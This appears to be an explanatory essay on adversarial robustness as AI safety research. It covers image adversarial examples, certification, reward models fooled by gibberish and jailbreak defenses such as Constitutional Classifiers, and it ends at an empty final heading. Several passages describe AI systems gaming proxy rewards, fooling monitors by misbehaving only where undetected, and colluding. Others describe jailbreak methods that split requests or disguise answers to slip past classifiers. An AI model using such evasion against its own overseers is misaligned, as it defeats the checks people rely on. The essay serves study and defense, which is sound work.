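# Adversarial robustness of neural networks as a safety problem with few capability spillovers

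## What adversarial robustness is and why it was recommended as safety research

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep behaving correctly when someone, or another AI system, searches for inputs that make it fail. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. It can be right on nearly every ordinary input and still go badly wrong on inputs that look ordinary to a person. Researchers have studied this weakness in image classifiers since about 2013, and more recently in language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside recommended the subject to people working on AI safety, partly because they thought progress on it would not make AI more capable in general.

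An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately constructs to make a model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet correctly labeled "panda" and shifted its pixel values by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. People cannot see the difference, but the network labeled the altered image "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reprints the example.

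Goodfellow and his coauthors chose the direction of each shift using the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. They also proposed an explanation for why such small shifts are enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. This total grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and a photograph has many thousands of pixel values. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the problem.

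Whether a model counts as robust depends on what the attacker may do. Researchers write this down as a threat model: a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers assume about ciphers. For images the usual limit on changes is a perturbation ball, meaning all inputs within a distance ε of the original under some chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm measures ordinary Euclidean distance. If f(x) is the class that the model assigns to image x, the model is robust at x when

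f(x') = f(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

This only makes sense if ε is small enough that the true class stays the same throughout the ball. A model that answers "gibbon" everywhere around the panda also meets the condition, even though it is wrong, so researchers report two figures that take correctness into account. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The two can differ widely. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had a clean accuracy of about 99 percent. When they altered the test images with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable to people, the network misclassified 89.4 percent of them, so its robust accuracy was at most 10.6 percent.

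The figure is "at most" because nobody can check every point in the ball. Carlini and colleagues define the target as a worst-case loss, E[max L(f(x'), y)]. For each test image x with true label y, this takes the loss at the allowed x' on which the model does worst, then averages over images. Computing that maximum exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run the strongest attacks they know, and a better attack can only lower the figure. A fair test therefore needs adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defense. An older attack may fail against a new defense simply because it was tuned for something else.

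Language models do not fit this scheme well. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse help with building weapons may refuse a direct request but comply when the same request is presented as part of a role-play. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why no perturbation ball applies. An image attack is meaningful only relative to an original image, because a classifier that changes its answer when a cat photo is replaced with a dog photo has made no mistake. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the input was, so the attacker can write anything and the model has to be robust to any possible text. There is also no formal definition of "harmful" to replace f(x') = f(x). Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful,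 and that model also makes mistakes.

### The argument for working on it

Hendrycks and Woodside made their case in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of posts. The fourth, "Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities", first discusses how research comes to have an unusually large impact and why safety work should start early. It then criticizes some safety researchers for discarding any proposal that they think would fail against an imagined future superintelligence. Hendrycks and Woodside think this habit discards useful work, treats safety as all or nothing, and leaves researchers with few experiments to run and little way of telling whether they are making progress. They would rather ask whether a piece of research improves the present situation.

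*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a companion paper for an academic audience, applies this incremental view by measuring reliability in "nines." A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so moving from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds one nine and cuts the failure rate tenfold. Incremental progress needs a metric, and for adversarial robustness that metric is robust accuracy under a stated threat model, which different teams can compute and try to raise.

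Hendrycks and Woodside answer the worry that a clever enough adversary will find whatever flaw remains by pointing to military and information security. Defenders in those fields seldom expect to make attacks impossible, and instead try to make them take more effort than they are worth to the attacker. Hendrycks and Woodside add that defenses improve along with attacks, so their relative strength matters more than the attacker's absolute strength.

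*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven published defenses, warns that slowing an attack down doesn't necessarily make a defense better. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defense and one second on another, and the two are otherwise equally robust, the slower one is no improvement, because ten seconds is still a negligible amount of time. The economic argument therefore holds only when a defense adds an amount of effort that is large by the attacker's own standards.

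The rest of the fourth post covers the side effects of safety research. Hendrycks and Woodside use "general capabilities" to mean broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and following instructions. A model that understands the world better can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, so safety research that also improves general capabilities has an uncertain net effect. That improvement is a capability spillover, which Hendrycks and Woodside call a "capabilities externality."

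Spillovers are hard to spot because many safety metrics improve as models get better. They illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Classifiers with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, tend to detect anomalies better too, so a team could report progress on safety after only building a better classifier. But if the trend is extended to perfect ImageNet accuracy, detection reaches only about 88 percent on its usual measure (AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal input). Researchers therefore also need methods that improve detection by more than gains in accuracy would. For this reason, they say researchers should measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and should prefer methods that improve safety relative to capabilities.

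Hendrycks and Woodside argued that learning from human preferences does badly by this rule, because people prefer smarter models, while adversarial robustness does well. Almost no paper on adversarial robustness had raised accuracy, which they attributed to the lack of a positive correlation between robustness and accuracy. This observation is fairly loose, since most of the work was on image classifiers and accuracy stands in for general capability. There was also at least one early exception, in which Goodfellow and colleagues slightly raised clean accuracy on handwritten digits by training on adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Woodside did not treat the rule as absolute, and wrote that there would be more reason to accept capability gains if safety work ever became impossible without them.

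The ratings sometimes attached to this argument come from the next post, "Open Problems in AI X-Risk", in which Hendrycks and Woodside score research areas with up to three dots. They give adversarial robustness three for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance as the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, neglectedness as how underexplored a problem is, and tractability as how much progress additional resources would likely produce. Importance is rated high on the claim that safe superintelligence requires high reliability, which in turn requires robustness. Neglectedness is rated low because the field is crowded; one of its papers had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had little more than 1,000. The post names two neglected areas within the field, large-scale systems (academics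 lacked the computing power) and attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand. The tractability rating reflects that there were problems ready to work on and that the research was "(slowly) progressing".

### Proxies and monitors

The fifth post recommends adversarial robustness research mainly because of concerns about proxies, rather than image errors like the misread panda, which are far from catastrophic. A proxy is a learned stand-in for a goal, such as a model that scores another system's actions. Human values are hard to write down as a formula, so developers may train one network to approximate them and then train a second AI system to earn a high score from it. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had already noted in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that this puts the second system in the position of an attacker. It has an incentive to take any bad action that the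 proxy scores highly.

Developers already use proxies of this kind. A reward model is a network trained on human judgments of which answers are better. It scores a chatbot's answers, and companies train chatbots to raise that score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. Answers written by GPT-5, a strong language model, scored an average of +17.48. Random strings of gibberish scored much lower, at −3.42. The researchers then had an optimizer search for high-scoring text, giving it access only to the reward model's scores. The optimizer also produced gibberish, but its outputs averaged +43.78, and all 800 sampled outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question.

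The proxy worked on ordinary answers and on random nonsense, but optimization found a region of nonsense where it failed, one that almost nobody would hit by chance. The researchers made this easier by pushing the search outside natural language and leaving out the penalty that developers normally use to keep a model close to its starting behavior, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would end in gibberish. It matters for the 2022 argument because it shows that a top benchmark rank is weak evidence of how well a proxy works when a model is optimized against it.

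A more robust proxy would help by making such regions harder to find. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that if gaming the score becomes hard enough, an AI system will find it easier to earn a high score by doing the task properly. The difficulty required depends on the optimizer, and nobody knows in advance what it will be for systems more capable than today's. Hendrycks and Mazeika also don't limit changes to a perturbation ball, since an AI system optimizing against a proxy has no reason to keep its changes small or invisible to people.

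The other reason is to make monitors harder to fool. People and AI systems will monitor AI systems for destructive behavior, and a monitored system may have reason to act in ways that the monitor misclassifies as harmless. A monitor that catches 99 percent of ordinary misbehavior gives little protection if the system can identify the other 1 percent and misbehave only in those ways.

Much of the research used photographs, a choice Hendrycks and Woodside defend on the ground that image attacks were the strongest available. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient to a damaging input. Text comes in discrete units, and attacks on it were weaker and often didn't use gradients. Hendrycks and Woodside reasoned that attacks will get stronger as AI does, so defenders should practice against the strongest ones they can get. Rando and colleagues confirm that gradient methods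 still worked less well on language models as of 2025. But they also report that human experts, using persuasion and long conversations, found better attacks on language models than automated search did. This somewhat weakens the argument for using images, because defending against gradient attacks on images gives no practice against human persuasion.

### Objections

The fifth post lists criticisms of each area, with a note that its authors do not necessarily agree with them. Four concern adversarial robustness.

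Most of the research studies particular small perturbations of images and ignores large distortions and unforeseen attacks, which are kinds the defender did not train or plan for. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the same complaint a year earlier, noting that malware does not need to resemble a harmless program and that someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. I think the best available reply is from Carlini and colleagues, who argue that resisting small perturbations does not imply resisting realistic attacks, but a model that fails even against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against the rest. This makes resistance to small perturbations a reasonable first goal.

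Critics also saw little knowledge carry over from work on images to work on text. This criticism challenges the decision to study images first, and it is more serious the more heavily advanced AI relies on language.

Defenses greatly reduced accuracy, so the post described robustness as "anticorrelated" with general capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside recommended the area because of this relationship, but it also gives rise to an objection. A method that lowers accuracy certainly does not spill over into capabilities, but developers may decline to use it, and the fourth post says that reducing capabilities is unlikely to help in practice for that reason. The post also includes an exception to the anticorrelation, since adversarial examples that people write by hand for text models do seem to improve general capabilities.

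The last objection is that two intelligent systems able to reason about each other will necessarily collude. Making the proxy robust would then not help, because it would choose not to resist. The post gives no argument that collusion is inevitable. Hendrycks and Woodside take collusion seriously elsewhere in the sequence, and propose research on honest AI as one way to make it less likely.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, accepted most of the diagnosis but drew a different conclusion in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its researchers divided alignment schemes, meaning plans for making an AI system pursue the intended goals, into a main system that acts in the world and helper systems that train or check it. They worried most that the main system would exploit the helpers, which is the same as the proxy and monitor problem. They doubted that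 greater capability would solve this problem. Their evidence was an adversary they had trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, a Go program. It won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

They disagreed with Hendrycks and Woodside about what to do next. Robustness research had already received a lot of attention but made only modest progress, and they rated its tractability low to medium. They put the chance of solving the problem before transformative AI at 20 percent, the chance of solving it afterwards at 45 percent, and the chance of never solving it at 35 percent, even though "solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. They labeled these estimates subjective guesses.

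FAR.AI was more excited about fault-tolerant alignment, which accepts that the models are vulnerable and tries to limit the damage. For instance, developers can keep the main system from querying its helpers, or use several different kinds of helpers so that a single trick does not fool them all. They can also occasionally return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it against the improved helper, which then only has to avoid being fooled by the same exploit twice. FAR.AI compared the choice between robustness and fault tolerance to computer security, where one can fix the holes in a program or restrict what the program may do. The comparison also shows why FAR.AI did not give up on robustness altogether, since even a system built on restricted privileges needs some core component that withstands attack.

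## How image classifiers are defended, and how far the defenses reach

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defense for image classifiers. Developers attack the network while they are training it, and adjust the weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with one gradient step per image, and later versions search for longer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the goal as

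min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label and δ the change an attacker makes. Training thus looks for the weights that make the worst-case loss smallest.

Their networks learn CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32-pixel color pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. A training step starts from a random δ in which no pixel value changes by more than ε = 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and updates δ:

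δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(gradient)).

Each round of the attack moves every pixel value by α = 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and a projection step then cuts back any total change larger than 8/255. Researchers call this method projected gradient ascent. After ten rounds, the program updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. The search makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

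This training does not guarantee robustness, because ten steps uphill may not reach the point of highest loss in the ball. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. That bound can be low even when the loss is high at a point the search missed.

### Testing a defense

Published estimates of robust accuracy have often been too high. The seven defenses that researchers broke in 2018 shared a weakness called gradient masking. For example, a defense might process the image in a way that makes the gradient zero or very noisy. Standard attacks then fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. An adaptive attack gets around this by replacing the processing step with a smooth approximation, or by averaging the gradient over many random runs.

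In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at least one of which works without gradients. The set needs no tuning, so a defender cannot get a flattering result by choosing poor attack settings. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing toolkit, reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

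AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard with fixed datasets and perturbation limits. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defense that only hinder gradient-based attacks, and its organizers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks that do better than AutoAttack. According to Talluri, a later method lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models.

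Newer defenses have also continued to fail under better testing, as earlier ones did. Diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before classifying it, had looked promising. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of the defense's random choices. According to Talluri, the defense's robustness collapsed once they corrected both errors.

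### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training has held up better, but progress has been slow even on small pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would be enough. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on varying amounts of synthetic data, and fitted the loss to a formula whose simplest form is

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, E and the exponents come from the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and E remains however large they get. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record, with a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent. The fitted curve levels off near 90 percent. They estimated that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly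 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

To find out why the curve levels off below 100 percent, three members of the team labeled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they got about 64 percent right. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 images right, average human accuracy on the full set is 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the attack had erased the labeled object or produced a fairly clear picture of something else.

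The researchers took this as evidence that the benchmark is partly unsolvable, which seems right. However, removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49 percent and people's to 96.46 percent. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than people. The human figure is also rough, because it comes from three members of the research team and the attack was optimized to fool the network rather than them.

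The record has since risen only a little. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogs 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, and the most robust on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent and a clean accuracy of 93.6 percent. It applies a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) to the already trained network from the scaling study, suppressing small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages. The catalog's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so a newer model may do somewhat better. After a decade of work, the best model in the catalog still misclassifies about a quarter of tiny pictures in ten classes when they are under attack, and its robustness comes with some loss of clean accuracy.

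### Attacks that the defender did not train for

These figures also describe only one kind of attack. Adversarial training corrects the errors that its search finds within the chosen ball of perturbations, so any protection against perturbations outside the ball is a side effect.

Neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ2 ball used for CIFAR-10 contains the other, so one limit may cover little of what the other allows. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who changes all of them by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of 0.0314 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 that RobustBench uses. But an attacker limited to that ℓ2 ball can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Larger distortions of the same type raise a similar difficulty, because doubling the ℓ∞ limit multiplies the volume of the ball by 2³⁰⁷².

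*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests ImageNet classifiers on attacks that were not used in their training, including four that the team invented. Existing defenses provided little robustness to these attacks, and the usual ℓ∞ test gave a narrow picture of how robust a model was.

Later benchmarks cover more attacks. MultiRobustBench, from 2023, tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that the models do worse than random guessing if the attacker can pick whichever attack works best, even where their average over attacks had improved. The worst case is the relevant one for safety, since an attacker has no reason to pick an average attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes a benchmark that applies 23 perturbation types to six datasets.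 Twelve of the perturbation types are adversarial (four attacks under each of three norms). The paper also cites earlier evidence that, for models trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data. A good score on a broad benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to robustness outside it.

Researchers have tried training on several attack types at once, changing the loss function, enlarging the network, and combining several networks into an ensemble. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from all of these as limited, and larger networks and ensembles as too resource-intensive for practical use. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside identified unforeseen attacks as a neglected part of the field, and the problem remains largely open.

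### Certificates

A different approach is to prove that no change to an image within a stated radius can alter the classifier's answer. Checking this exactly for an ordinary network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the computation can become impractical as networks grow. Researchers therefore build classifiers for which a proof takes little computation.

One way is to limit how quickly the network's scores can change. A classifier computes a score for each class, F(x), and picks the highest. Its scores are L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

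‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ.

Suppose class y has the highest score at x, and let the margin M be its lead over the runner-up. Write Δ for the change in the scores when the attacker adds δ. The lead over another class j then changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the product of Δ with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2‖Δ‖₂, which is at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂. The attacker cannot overturn the answer until this reaches M, and so the certified radius is

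r = M / (L√2).

If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.7, then r = 0.3/1.414 = 0.212. This covers 36/255 (0.141), a radius that researchers often report, but not 108/255 (0.424). Computing r takes a single run of the network.

It is hard to make L small without ruining the classifier. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but for ordinary networks this product is far larger than the true constant. If each of 20 layers could double a distance, the bound would be 2²⁰, or about a million, and the certificate would be worthless. Designers therefore often force every layer to have a constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce wide margins. Standard attention layers, on which modern language models depend, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built around attention) certified at radii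 comparable to those of convolutional image models.

Randomized smoothing avoids this constraint and can start from any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. A result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019 gives the ℓ2 radius as

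r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 97.7 percent of the time against a runner-up at 2.3 percent has a radius of about 1.

The program cannot observe p_A and p_B directly, so it estimates them by sampling, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer and the program accepts a 0.1 percent chance of error, it can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to just 3.8σ. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even an error rate below 0.1 percent too high for security-critical uses. They add that the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, which has confined most evaluations to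 at most 1,000 test images.

Their own system, also called LipNeXt, is a Lipschitz network with up to 2 billion weights. It is built largely from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so L is exactly 1 for those layers. Earlier methods used a lot of computation to keep matrices orthogonal during training. Hu and colleagues instead update each matrix along the surface formed by the orthogonal matrices, using an approximation that takes little computation and works because each update is small. In the table, certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate covering the stated radius.

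| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separate models, each trained for its own radius. At radius 1, the result is a large improvement on an earlier Lipschitz network's 14.2 percent. At 36/255, the gain is small because the best earlier network had already reached 40.7 percent, using 86 million weights and extra generated images. The clean accuracies are also low for ImageNet, where Bunzel gives a median of 82.6 percent for ordinary models.

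The certified balls are small, too. A standard 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 pixel values. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 1 evenly over them, each value moves by about 0.0026, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image file. The ball that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, extends to an ℓ2 distance of about 6. A certificate at radius 1 therefore leaves most of that ball uncovered, and certified accuracies are not directly comparable with the tested accuracies on RobustBench.

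A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified robust accuracy counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires labeled test images. In deployment, images have no labels, and a wrong answer can have as large a certified radius as a right one.

### Why adversarial examples persist

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They doubt that the linear explanation from 2014 is enough, since attacks that take many small steps work better than single-step attacks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 percent confidence. They claim that this set has far more dimensions than the set of images that people would put in the class.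 Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network would classify as cats exponentially many images that no person would recognize as cats. A set that fills nearly all of image space also passes close to every image, so a small change to any image is enough to move it into the set.

The researchers sample the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence is high. They measure dimension with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10 if the variation is equal in every direction. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

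If this account is right, more robust networks should have manifolds that are lower in dimension and farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had manifolds with a dimension of about 250, measured by participation ratio. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to people, but in the most robust networks, samples from a few classes with unusually low dimension were recognizable horses, dogs or deer. The noisy samples are the image counterpart of the gibberish that a reward model scored above GPT-5's answers.

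The evidence for a causal link is weaker. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have a low-dimensional manifold, so the comparison shows only a correlation. Robust training might lower the dimension without the lower dimension causing the robustness. Part of the correlation may also come from the sampling method. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops soon after it leaves the random starting image, so the samples keep most of their initial noise and appear high-dimensional regardless of the full set's dimension.

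The causal argument comes from a toy model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the largest distance that a perturbation within the 8/255 limit can cover. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but does not explain why such small attacks succeed.

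The human side of the comparison is also approximate, because the researchers measured collections of photographs, which leave out other things people would call a cat, such as drawings and grainy pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, gives another reason for caution in its title: a network can become more robust without learning to sort images as people do. Training networks specifically for lower-dimensional manifolds and checking whether their robust accuracy rises would test the geometric account more directly.

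## How language models are defended against jailbreaks, and why defenses keep failing

An attacker can rewrite a request completely or spread it over several messages, so defenders of language models have no perturbation ball to search or certify. But automated search for attacks is slow, because a language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list), and it is hard to predict how swapping one token will affect the answer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GCG, a standard gradient-based attack, which tries 512 candidate texts at each of 500 steps to find a suffix of only 20 tokens.

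Language models used to judge whether an answer is harmful can disagree widely. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five language models from different companies judge 6,840 answers that an automated check had flagged as harmful. One judge rated 66.5 percent of them harmful and another only 20 percent, so an attack's measured success rate depends partly on which model judges the answers.

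Much of the research concentrates on universal jailbreaks, single methods that bypass the safeguards across many harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain this focus in *Constitutional Classifiers* by noting that an untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. A method that works reliably therefore helps such a person much more than one lucky answer.

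### The layers of defense

Companies usually combine several defenses. Refusal training uses example conversations to teach the model itself to decline harmful requests. It handles direct requests well but often fails when an attacker presents the same request differently. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model without further safeguards refused only 14 percent of jailbreak attempts.

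Other methods use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Developers can train the model so that harmful activations no longer lead to a harmful answer, or leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations. The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score. These methods can fail when an attacker searches for text that produces a harmful answer while keeping the monitored signal low.

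A safeguard classifier is a separate model that receives the user's request, the answer or both, and blocks exchanges it scores as harmful. It is often smaller than the model it protects, so an attacker may be able to evade it with a language or encoding that only the larger model can interpret. Classifiers that check only final answers can also miss unsafe behavior when the model works as an agent, using tools and storing information. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's plans, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when a defense had filtered the final response.

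A company can monitor accounts over time and ban people who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, but bans do little if people can easily open new accounts. It can also patch jailbreaks, but this depends on someone reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they hear about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

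### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed account of a classifier defense. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution," a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is not. The rules might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then translated and paraphrased them, added known jailbreak techniques, and used the results to train two classifiers. One screened requests, and the other scored the answer after every token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

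The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A more practical version cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, while refusing an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and adding 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, someone later found one universal jailbreak during a bug bounty on the first-generation system.

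*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers. One splits a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and the other has the model disguise its answer. Both exploit the two classifiers working separately. Such attacks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under another. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

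The new system evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. This made the system harder to fool but increased computation by half, so the team added a first stage that needs less computation, screens every exchange, and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

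Training the probe was difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. Ordinary training would penalize it for giving a low score to a harmless opening that happened to come before a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to get z_t, and weight the error at position t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ),

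where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange and τ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions with low scores then count for almost nothing, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, since one alarm can be enough to stop an answer.

In use, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because a probe and a classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do.

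The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
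| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well supported. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and the system would refuse about one query in 2,000. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

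No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. The bounty hunters also found none for the two-stage version without the probe, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters' failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence about what stronger attackers could do.

### Why published defenses fail

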